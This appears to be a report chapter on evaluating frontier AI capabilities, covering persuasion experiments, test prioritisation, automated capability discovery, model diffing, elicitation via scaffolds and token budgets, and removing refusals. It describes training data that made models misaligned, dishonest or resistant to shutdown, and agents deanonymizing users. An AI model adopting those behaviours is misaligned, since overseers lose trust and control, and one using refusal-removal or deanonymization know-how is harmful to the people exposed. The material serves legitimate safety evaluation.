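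Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast doubt on the role of information. They tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people, reusing the prompt that had worked best in the earlier experiments, which told the model to give facts and evidence. The prompt brought no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut the shift in the share of people who took GPT-5's side from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The elicitation method that works best for one model can therefore make another look much less persuasive than it is.

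Chen and colleagues also found that models beat campaign advertisements on immigration, by 20.3 points to 13.5. But the advertisement was a video of less than a minute, while the typical conversation included more than 600 words from the model. Length and format may explain some of the difference.

These effects are large for political persuasion, but they fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, a model raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, relative to a control group. When people had a new chance to donate about four and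 a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

Sceptics can also point out that the participants were paid to take part and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with a political campaign's chatbot. The small lasting effect would matter more if people talked to the same persuasive model every day, but these experiments did not test that.

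### Why persuasion takes longer to test than hacking

An evaluator can run an exploit test hundreds of times on identical copies of a program and have another program check the results. A persuasion test needs new people for each comparison, because a conversation may change a participant's views. It also needs many people, because opinions differ far more between people than the effects differ between models.

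Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for people's starting views. An experiment would need about 500 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. To detect 1.6 points, the estimated gain from ten times more computing, it would need about 2,500 per model. Comparing two models would then require 5,000 conversations, which at 14 minutes each would take nearly 1,200 hours of participants' time. Comparing every checkpoint this way would be impractical, and a follow-up after several months would come too late to affect most releases.

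Attitude change is also only a proxy for harm, since a model may persuade someone with good arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in public policy, finance and health that measure how often a model uses manipulative methods and, separately, how much it changes people's beliefs and decisions. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Using both measures helps distinguish propensity from capability, but measuring changes in beliefs and decisions still requires human participants.

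Simulated audiences and counting claims are both much cheaper than human experiments. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 study, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. An evaluator could count claims and check their accuracy at each checkpoint, then run a human experiment when either changed sharply. The count alone would have been misleading for GPT-5, because the prompt that made it cite more evidence also made it less persuasive.

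## Deciding what to test for, including abilities nobody listed

Meta tested Code World Model in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A short, fixed list of test areas makes results comparable across models, but it doesn't reflect what the developers changed in training. An evaluator can do better by basing the list on those changes, then searching for abilities that no list would include.

### From a training run to a list of tests

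Deciding what to test for starts with listing everything that has changed since the last fully assessed model. That model may be several releases back, and small updates add up. The list should cover the training data, the behavior the rewards actually reinforce, and the tools the model can now use.

The next step is to break each target skill into component skills. "Good at coding" is too broad to be useful, while "can work out from a crash which line of code caused it" is about right. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web search, divides the model's behaviour into 183 narrow capabilities in 18 categories and tests each capability with differently worded questions at three levels of difficulty.

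For each component, the evaluator then asks which harmful tasks need it. A component matters most if it affects the step where earlier models usually failed.

The last step is to compare the list with developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies name the dangers they test for and say what they will do about them. Starting with the frameworks would tend to limit the list to dangers that someone has already named. If the frameworks omit a harmful task on the list, someone has to decide what test result would be serious. If a framework names a danger that the list lacks, that danger should still get a quick test, since the analysis may have missed something.

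Suppose a company has trained an assistant to maintain software. Since the last full assessment, the company has added 40,000 bug-fixing tasks, some involving security flaws, and rewarded the model when hidden tests passed. It has also given the model a command line and web search for sessions of up to eight hours. For each harmful task being considered for testing, the evaluator rates three things from 1 to 3: how much the training probably improved the skills it shares with the task, how much those skills matter at the task's hardest step, and how much harm the task could do. The evaluator then multiplies the ratings to get a rough priority.

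| Test | Skills shared with the training | Likely gain | Hardest step | Harm | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing exploits for known flaws | Reproducing crashes, tracing input, debugging | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Attacking a simulated network | Using a command line, recovering from errors | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Linking anonymous accounts to people | Searching the web, weighing evidence | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
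| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Diagnosing a fault from its symptoms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing opinions in conversation | Explaining things clearly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two tests at the top of the list should get a good scaffold and hundreds of attempts. Account linking needs a smaller trial on profiles whose owners have agreed to it. For laboratory work, an existing set of questions would do as a first check, and for persuasion the evaluator could count the claims the model makes in a sample of conversations. The three areas Meta covered include chemistry, which is missing from this list, so the evaluator adds a small chemistry test. None of the three areas includes account linking.

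These ratings are guesses, and changing one can reorder the list. If the likely gain in account linking were 3 instead of 2, that test would tie for second place. Because the ratings are multiplied, one low guess can also put a severe danger near the bottom of the list, so any task with a harm rating of 3 should get at least a small test. The evaluator also shouldn't rate a likely gain as low just because the training data contains nothing on the subject. Anthropic says Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without being trained on cyber tasks.

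### Abilities that users and outside researchers found

On Monday, 18 September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model meant for writing English text. A user reported the same day that it could play chess. By Friday, Carlini (2023) had described it in *Playing chess with large language models* as playing at roughly the level of skilled human players. It made thousands of moves, all of them legal, including in positions that had never appeared online.

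Few people would have expected earlier models to be good at chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* recalls that videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves were a popular joke, though with the right prompt it could play at a rating of around 1000. The same post puts GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000. Carlini gave that model the record of a game in standard chess notation and had it continue the text. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when he reached the same positions through implausible sequences of moves.

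An inventory of the training data might have led evaluators to test for chess. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. If the data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was similar, that model had seen a lot of good chess. But evaluators could not have predicted from an inventory how well each model would play, since GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves, despite having chess games in its training data.

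In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 model similarly found, within days of its release, that it could often work out where a photo was taken from clues such as road markings and plants.

Linking anonymous accounts to people is a more serious case. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. For this part of the study, the researchers prompted existing models without any special training. People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so the success rate for most anonymous accounts would be lower.

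The agent could also identify scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. Another researcher, Li, had already matched six scientists in the same collection to their published papers. The same skill could threaten anonymous peer review, in which reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper.

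Lermen and colleagues, who are outside researchers, reported this ability in February 2026, but their work does not establish when models first gained it, which could have been some time earlier. The chess and photograph cases came to light within days partly because those abilities are fun to show off and easy to check. Someone who used a model to unmask a critic or find a former partner would have good reason to keep quiet, so evaluators can't count on users to report harmful abilities as quickly.

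A second experiment shows how such an ability can come from ordinary skills. It tested a system for matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, with the requirement that 99% of its answers be right. Searching for similar profiles found 4.4% of the matches, and having a model reason about the best candidates raised that to 45.1%. Developers train models to search and weigh evidence because customers want research assistants. An evaluator who started from those skills could have thought of this test, but it would not have been on a list limited to weapons and hacking.

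### Having one model invent tests for another

Evaluators can also automate some of the exploring that users do after a release. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model invent tasks for another to attempt. The proposing model is given a random sample of the tasks collected so far and writes a new kind of task, with instructions, examples and a scoring method. It compares its proposal with the most similar tasks in the collection and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way. The other model attempts the remaining tasks, the results go into the collection, and the process repeats. Afterwards, software groups similar tasks, and the proposing model writes a report on what the groups show.

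With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement about which answers were correct. The automatic scores were slightly too generous and less reliable on tasks that people rated very difficult.

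Generous scoring is tolerable in a first search because a person can recheck the surprising successes. Unreliable scoring of very difficult tasks is a bigger problem, since a newly dangerous ability is likely to show up in those tasks. The tasks were also limited to a single text reply, so this kind of search would not have found the account-linking ability, which required the agent to search the web.

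About 20% of proposals were still new when the search stopped after 5,000 rounds. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose tasks instead, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 clusters, including subjects GPT-4o had not covered. If a search finds nothing alarming, the model may not have proposed the right task, so it makes sense to use several models to propose tasks.

None of the abilities that Lu and colleagues highlight is dangerous, and they recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests. An evaluator could adapt it to look for capabilities gained as a side effect by running the finished collection of tasks on checkpoints from before and after a stage of training, much as the researchers reused GPT-4o's tasks to test a smaller Llama model. The evaluator could then ask which harmful tasks use the same skills as the clusters on which the model improved most.

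Small improvements would be hard to detect because 1,330 tasks split into 25 clusters leaves only about 53 per cluster. For a model that solves roughly half the tasks in a cluster, a rise of less than about 19 percentage points could be chance. Even if nothing had changed, about one of the 25 clusters would pass a conventional test of statistical significance. The evaluator would need to write more tasks for any cluster that seemed to improve before relying on the result.

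*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes a more systematic successor. A model divides a subject into areas and the areas into capabilities, then writes and checks tasks for each capability. For mathematics, this produced 78 capabilities and 8,529 tasks. To avoid testing every capability, the method places those with similar descriptions near each other on a map and predicts the untested scores from the tested ones nearby. It can also choose to test next the capability whose predicted score is least certain.

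This saves money if related capabilities have similar scores, as Afkanpour and colleagues assume. It could miss an isolated ability, because ordinary scores on related capabilities would make the prediction look safe. The evaluator also has to choose the subject, so the method can fill gaps within mathematics or computer security but will not discover an ability outside the chosen subject, such as unmasking anonymous writers.

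### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers can also look for whatever training changed, without deciding in advance what to test for. They call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines differ between two versions of a file. Researchers can compare what the two models write or their internal computations.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the answers that two versions of a model gave to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group in a sentence, such as "one version uses more tables". A judge model then checked these sentences against answers to 500 new prompts.

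The method found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method also detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had become harmful, though this showed up in only 3.4% of cases. It missed the change in a model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever affected the answers to these prompts.

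A rise in hacking skill could escape notice in the same way. People seldom ask a chatbot for something at the limit of its ability, and two models may answer an easy question about code equally well even if only one can write an exploit. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that suit the behaviour of interest. For capabilities, that would mean difficult tasks, and evaluators would still have to decide which abilities to test.

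Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that don't appear in its answers. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared these scores on ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often. A model fine-tuned on cake baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else, though not high enough for the model to write the word. On models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

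Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked further inside. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text.
2. Record the activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
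4. Interpret the result by finding which words it resembles, and by adding an amplified copy to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it then writes.

An AI agent with these activation results and five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results identified it for 39%.

All 33 models had narrow training, however. When Minder and colleagues tried the method on models with broad chat training, they found little or no trace of that training. The agents also failed when the training data contained as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues' method was more robust, and still found relevant words when there was twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. A commercial coding run includes many kinds of data, so the resulting model may be harder to interpret than most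 of these experimental models.

Crosscoders compare models by concepts instead of average differences. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features, patterns of activity that each correspond roughly to one concept, and uses it to reconstruct the activations of two models. If a feature helps reconstruct only one model's activations, the other model may lack that feature. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model, which let them compare models from different companies. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in one model, American exceptionalism in another, and refusal to reproduce copyrighted text in a third. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected.

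A feature that seems new in the fine-tuned model may already exist in the original. In tests on artificial data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains two ways a concept shared by both models can seem exclusive to the fine-tuned one. Crosscoder training favours using few features, which can erase the original model's share of a feature. Or the original model may represent the concept with a combination of other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the crosscoder learned its dictionary.

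So far, these methods have mainly revealed topics, styles, opinions and refusals, and none of the results described here revealed a new skill. A model can get better at a task by using familiar concepts more reliably, in which case there may be no new concept to find. Diffing is still useful for choosing tests. If words about memory errors become more prominent after a coding run, that is a good reason to move exploit writing up the list of tests, but if no such change appears, exploit writing should keep its place on the list.

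### Predicting side effects from the training data

Model diffing can begin only after training. If developers could predict side effects from the data, they could change the data or prepare the right tests before training. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) shows why such predictions are difficult. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

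Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone did not cause the change, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples made the difference. An inventory that listed only "6,000 coding examples with security flaws" would omit that intent.

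One such experiment can't show whether side effects are predictable in general, so researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley set out to produce thousands of cases. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if from the nineteenth century. For each, they searched for small datasets that looked like ordinary training material but made a model more likely to show the behaviour. In one method, a model repeatedly revised descriptions of datasets and kept the most successful. They tested the candidate datasets by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion weights on about 150 examples at a time.

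After further checks, 6,575 datasets remained. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on them, 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. Ye and colleagues cite a similar case in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported that training it on a dataset of business skills had made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

The researchers then asked people to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant read examples from a dataset and chose from the eight behaviours. The 21 machine-learning researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and a leading OpenAI model 86%. Because many datasets caused several of the behaviours, random guessing would have scored 50%.

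When the model did not name the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% and beaten the human experts. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the model still did better than the experts, scoring 57% to their 21%, with chance at 12.5%.

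Both studies concern propensities rather than capabilities. GPT-4o could already have written a malicious answer before its fine-tuning, and acting distressed takes no new skill. Predicting such changes successfully does not show that anyone can predict a rise in the ability to write exploits or troubleshoot laboratory work.

To study capabilities in the same way, researchers would need many training runs, with test scores from before and after each one. They would have to try equally hard to draw out the ability both times, because otherwise a model that had only become more willing would seem more able. They would also need comparison runs on the same amount of other data. Each run would cost far more than Transluce's, because a model with 1.7 billion weights is probably too small to acquire the most worrying skills and 150 examples may be too few to teach them. Starting with harmless abilities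 such as chess would be safer, since a public dataset that makes models better at attacks would itself be dangerous.

Some early evidence on predicting capabilities comes from mathematics. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied 18 training runs on two small base models and asked which problems each run would help the model solve. Different runs on the same base model led to gains on largely the same problems. Information available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem, accounted for only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24% for the other. For one of the two, a problem's similarity to public training data was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with how much the model improved on it.

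The gains of a model already trained from the same base predicted a new run's gains better than all the advance information combined. The average correlation was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the advance information. The two base models improved on largely different problems, so a result from one was a poor guide to the other. These were gains in the target skill, and side capabilities may be harder to predict.

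Duan's result still suggests an inexpensive way to improve the ranked list. If the developer has an earlier checkpoint trained from the same base model, the evaluator can run the candidate tests on both and raise the priority of tests where the checkpoint did better than the base model. A new base model has no such checkpoint, so the evaluator has to base the ratings on the inventory alone.

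## Drawing out what the model can do

Evaluators should put most of their effort into the tests at the top of the ranked list, because a model's first score can be far below its best. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability applies only to one test configuration unless it describes the elicitation used.

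It makes sense to start with a plain prompt, then add help to the model, beginning with whatever takes the least effort. After each step, the evaluator should read the transcripts of what the model wrote and did for signs of what to try next.

| Step after the plain prompt | Main cost | Sign in the transcripts that it may help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples and expert prompting | Hours of an expert's time | The model misreads the format or never tries a standard method |
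| Repeated attempts | Each attempt costs as much as the first | The model solves a task in one run and fails it in the next |
| Tools and scaffold | Days or weeks of engineering | The model guesses what it could have looked up, or forgets what it has found |
| Larger token budget | Roughly $10 a run at 50 million tokens | Runs hit the limit while still making progress |
| A version without refusals | The developer's cooperation, or some retraining | The model declines, or describes a solution without carrying it out |
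| Fine-tuning on the task | Up to millions of dollars | The model makes the same kind of mistake in run after run |

The order is only a guide. For example, if a model refuses most of a test, the evaluator should deal with the refusals before paying for longer runs.

### Better prompts

A plain prompt shows what the model does without help, and failures at this stage often have trivial causes. The biology tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* asked models to answer in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS", replacing "$LETTERS" with their choices. Some models copied the dollar sign. The evaluators removed it before scoring, since the software would otherwise have counted those answers as missing.

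METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists other failures of this kind (2024). A model may claim that it can't use the internet when it can, do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it, or wait for approval that won't come. An attentive reader can spot these in a transcript without knowing the subject.

Worked examples show a model what a good answer looks like, and an expert's instructions can point it to a method it would not otherwise try. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM 5.2 a general procedure for analysing security flaws, with no hints about particular ones. The model checked its evidence in the recommended way in 98.4% of runs with the procedure, compared with 0.1% without it. Its score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, rose from 43.3% to 46.5%, even though it had 15 minutes per attempt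 instead of an hour.

Expert prompts can also lower a model's performance. For example, telling GPT-5 to use facts and evidence made it less persuasive. To guard against this, evaluators can try several prompts on practice tasks and use the best one in the real test.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A model's output usually varies from run to run, so a model that fails once may succeed on another try. Evaluators measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They run a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and work out how often *k* runs picked at random from the *n* would include a success:

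pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and the model succeeded three times. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those runs, 35 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%.

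The formula gives 100% for eight attempts because the sample is so small that any eight of those ten runs must include a success. The true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the real chance of at least one success in three attempts could be from 20% to 96%. When no run succeeds, the formula gives zero for every *k*, but a model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

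For a set of tasks, evaluators calculate pass@*k* for each task and average the results. Two models that both score 20% on single attempts can have very different pass@10 scores. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on any given attempt has a pass@10 of 89%, while a model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 20%.

Beam's results on a biosecurity task show how much a few attempts can raise a model's score. The model worked as an agent with tools and had three attempts at each of ten targets. A jury of three other models graded each attempt from 0 to 1. Beam's average score was 27.9%, eleventh among 13 models. When the evaluators counted only its best attempt at each target, it scored 51.6% and ranked fifth. It never refused. Beam's developer, Reflection, attributed the uneven results mainly to the model choosing and carrying out strategies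 inconsistently.

This best-of-three score is not a pass@3, because attempts could earn partial credit. Inconsistent grading may also have raised it. If a jury gave three equally good attempts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the best-of-three score would be 0.4, above the average of 0.3. On a related task that a program graded as pass or fail, Beam passed 23 of 28 attempts (82%) and solved all ten targets at least once, for a pass@3 of 100%. Reflection left out two further attempts that ran out of time after repeated faulty tool calls. Counting them as failures would lower the pass rate to 77%.

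Extra attempts are most useful to someone who can tell which one worked. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, but a novice with three laboratory plans may be unable to pick the good one. The average score across attempts is therefore probably a better guide to what the novice would get.

The number of attempts also has to be realistic. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated from a fitted curve that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% pass rate on professional-level hacking challenges. They thought so many attempts might be feasible for someone searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

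### Tools and scaffolds

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest lets the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another makes it write a plan first, and the most elaborate divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

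The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, at the harder level Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. A scaffold that was good enough for an older model may therefore not be good enough for a newer one.

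The way a scaffold handles memory can matter as much as its overall design. A long task can overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Yang and colleagues tested three ways of handling this on OpenAegis, a model they had trained for security work. It solved 52.1% of CyberGym tasks when the scaffold kept the full history, 45.6% when it cut text, and 58.1% when it replaced the history with a structured summary once the window was 90% full. Summarising at 80% lowered the score to 54.5%. Evaluators could easily leave this threshold out of a report, even though changing it made a difference of 3.6 points here.

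Good scaffolds take time to build. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one study. A model may also fail to use a new tool. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser for hacking challenges and trained the model to use it, but it did not try to browse in 74% of runs. It found something helpful by browsing in only 4% of runs.

### Larger token budgets

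AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount of progress. On The Last Ones, one of the two networks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million.

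Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, it would need hundreds of times more tokens to complete the remaining 16 steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole range within 100 million tokens in some runs. Giving a model more tokens can reveal a good deal of hidden ability, but it is a poor substitute for using a better model.

The same pattern appears on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of one set of hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model, which most developers can afford, but the cost adds up over many checkpoints.

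Budgets also affect comparisons between versions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. When the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Someone comparing two checkpoints on the smaller budget could miss much of what changed between them.

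Outside computer security, the results vary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger budgets than published tests usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tried | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
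| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests are not surprising, since their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, a budget far too small for a hacking test may be ample for a test on medical advice.

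To judge whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues looked at how fast the score was still rising at the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as levelling off. A score that rises from 40% at 50 million tokens to 43% at 100 million has a growth of 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, so the test stopped too early. A flat curve needs checking too, because a limit on turns or time can flatten it. METR (2026) points out that evaluators can't report the score at which a curve levels off if it never does. They can instead report the score at a stated cost, or the cost of reaching a stated score.

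The company Irregular, AISI's partner in the hacking tests, proposes choosing budgets by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Suppose 100 attempts at $10 each produce 20 successes, and 100 attempts at $30 each produce 25. The smaller budget has the lower cost per success, at $50 rather than $120, but the larger one produces five more successes for an extra $2,000, or $400 each, which a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what ordinary misuse would cost, but it can be too small to find the limit of a model's ability.

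A large budget also does not help a model that stops early. ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, has a version that urges a model to continue if it finishes with turns left. Cheng and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if the model succeeded with or without this urging, so their total of 21 exploited flaws does not show how much the urging helped.

McFadyen and colleagues measured something similar. They told models only that their answer had been saved and invited them to improve it or try another approach. On software repairs, this raised the share of tasks solved by 12.7 percentage points over the first answer, and models that reached a correct solution kept it. On medical advice, models also produced better answers but often replaced them with worse ones, so a user who took the last answer would not have got the full benefit.

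Telling the model whether each answer was right helped much more on expert questions, raising the gain from further answers from 9.3 points to 25.2. Evaluators should give this feedback only if a real attacker would have it. Someone testing an exploit would, but someone asking an obscure biology question usually wouldn't.

### Versions without refusals

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by its compliance, and define the safety gap as the rise in that score when someone removes the model's safeguards. If compliance goes from 5% to 95%, the gap is about 0.50 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.77 for one with 85% accuracy. The gap widened with model size in both model families they tested. Their toolkit also checks the quality of answers to harmless questions, because removing safeguards can damage a model, which would lead testers to underestimate the danger.

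Removing refusals raises a model's score only if refusals were lowering it. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a retrained version scored higher than human experts. The results for hacking are different. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared two models with versions that other people had published as free of refusals, using CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and part of CyberGym.

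| Model and test | Tasks | Solved by the original | Solved by the altered version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it would have lost significance if one of the tasks that only the altered version solved had been a tie. Runs by outside providers on the same 120 tasks gave the opposite result. The original GLM solved 69 and the altered one solved 56, though the providers' models, scaffolds and grading may have differed. Nobody has verified that the altered versions differ from the originals only in their refusals.

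The original models may not have refused these tasks. A model that reviewed excerpts from 650 of their runs found no refusals. In 41 cases across the study, the altered version succeeded where the original had failed. The original had run out of allowed steps in 18 of those cases and had stopped without a recorded finish in 22, so a longer run might have helped more than removing refusals.

A refusal can be hard to tell from a lack of ability. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss never refused their hacking tests, but Meta saw it describe solutions without carrying them out and called that a soft refusal. OpenAI's researchers also saw it give up on promising approaches too soon, which they treated as a general weakness at long tasks. A transcript that ends early could show either a soft refusal or this weakness, and comparing it with one from a version of the model trained not to refuse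 is a good way to find out which.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Before making the weights of gpt-oss public, OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that rigorous tests of a model with public weights should cover a reasonable range of ways malicious people could modify it. Wallace and colleagues, who did the retraining, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

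The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. It still scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by a point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

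Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on simulated networks every version scored zero unless it received hints. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful runs, or choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, added no more than four points. In the transcripts, the model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled tools and gave up early. These are general weaknesses on long tasks, and gpt-oss had already had a lot of training meant to fix them.

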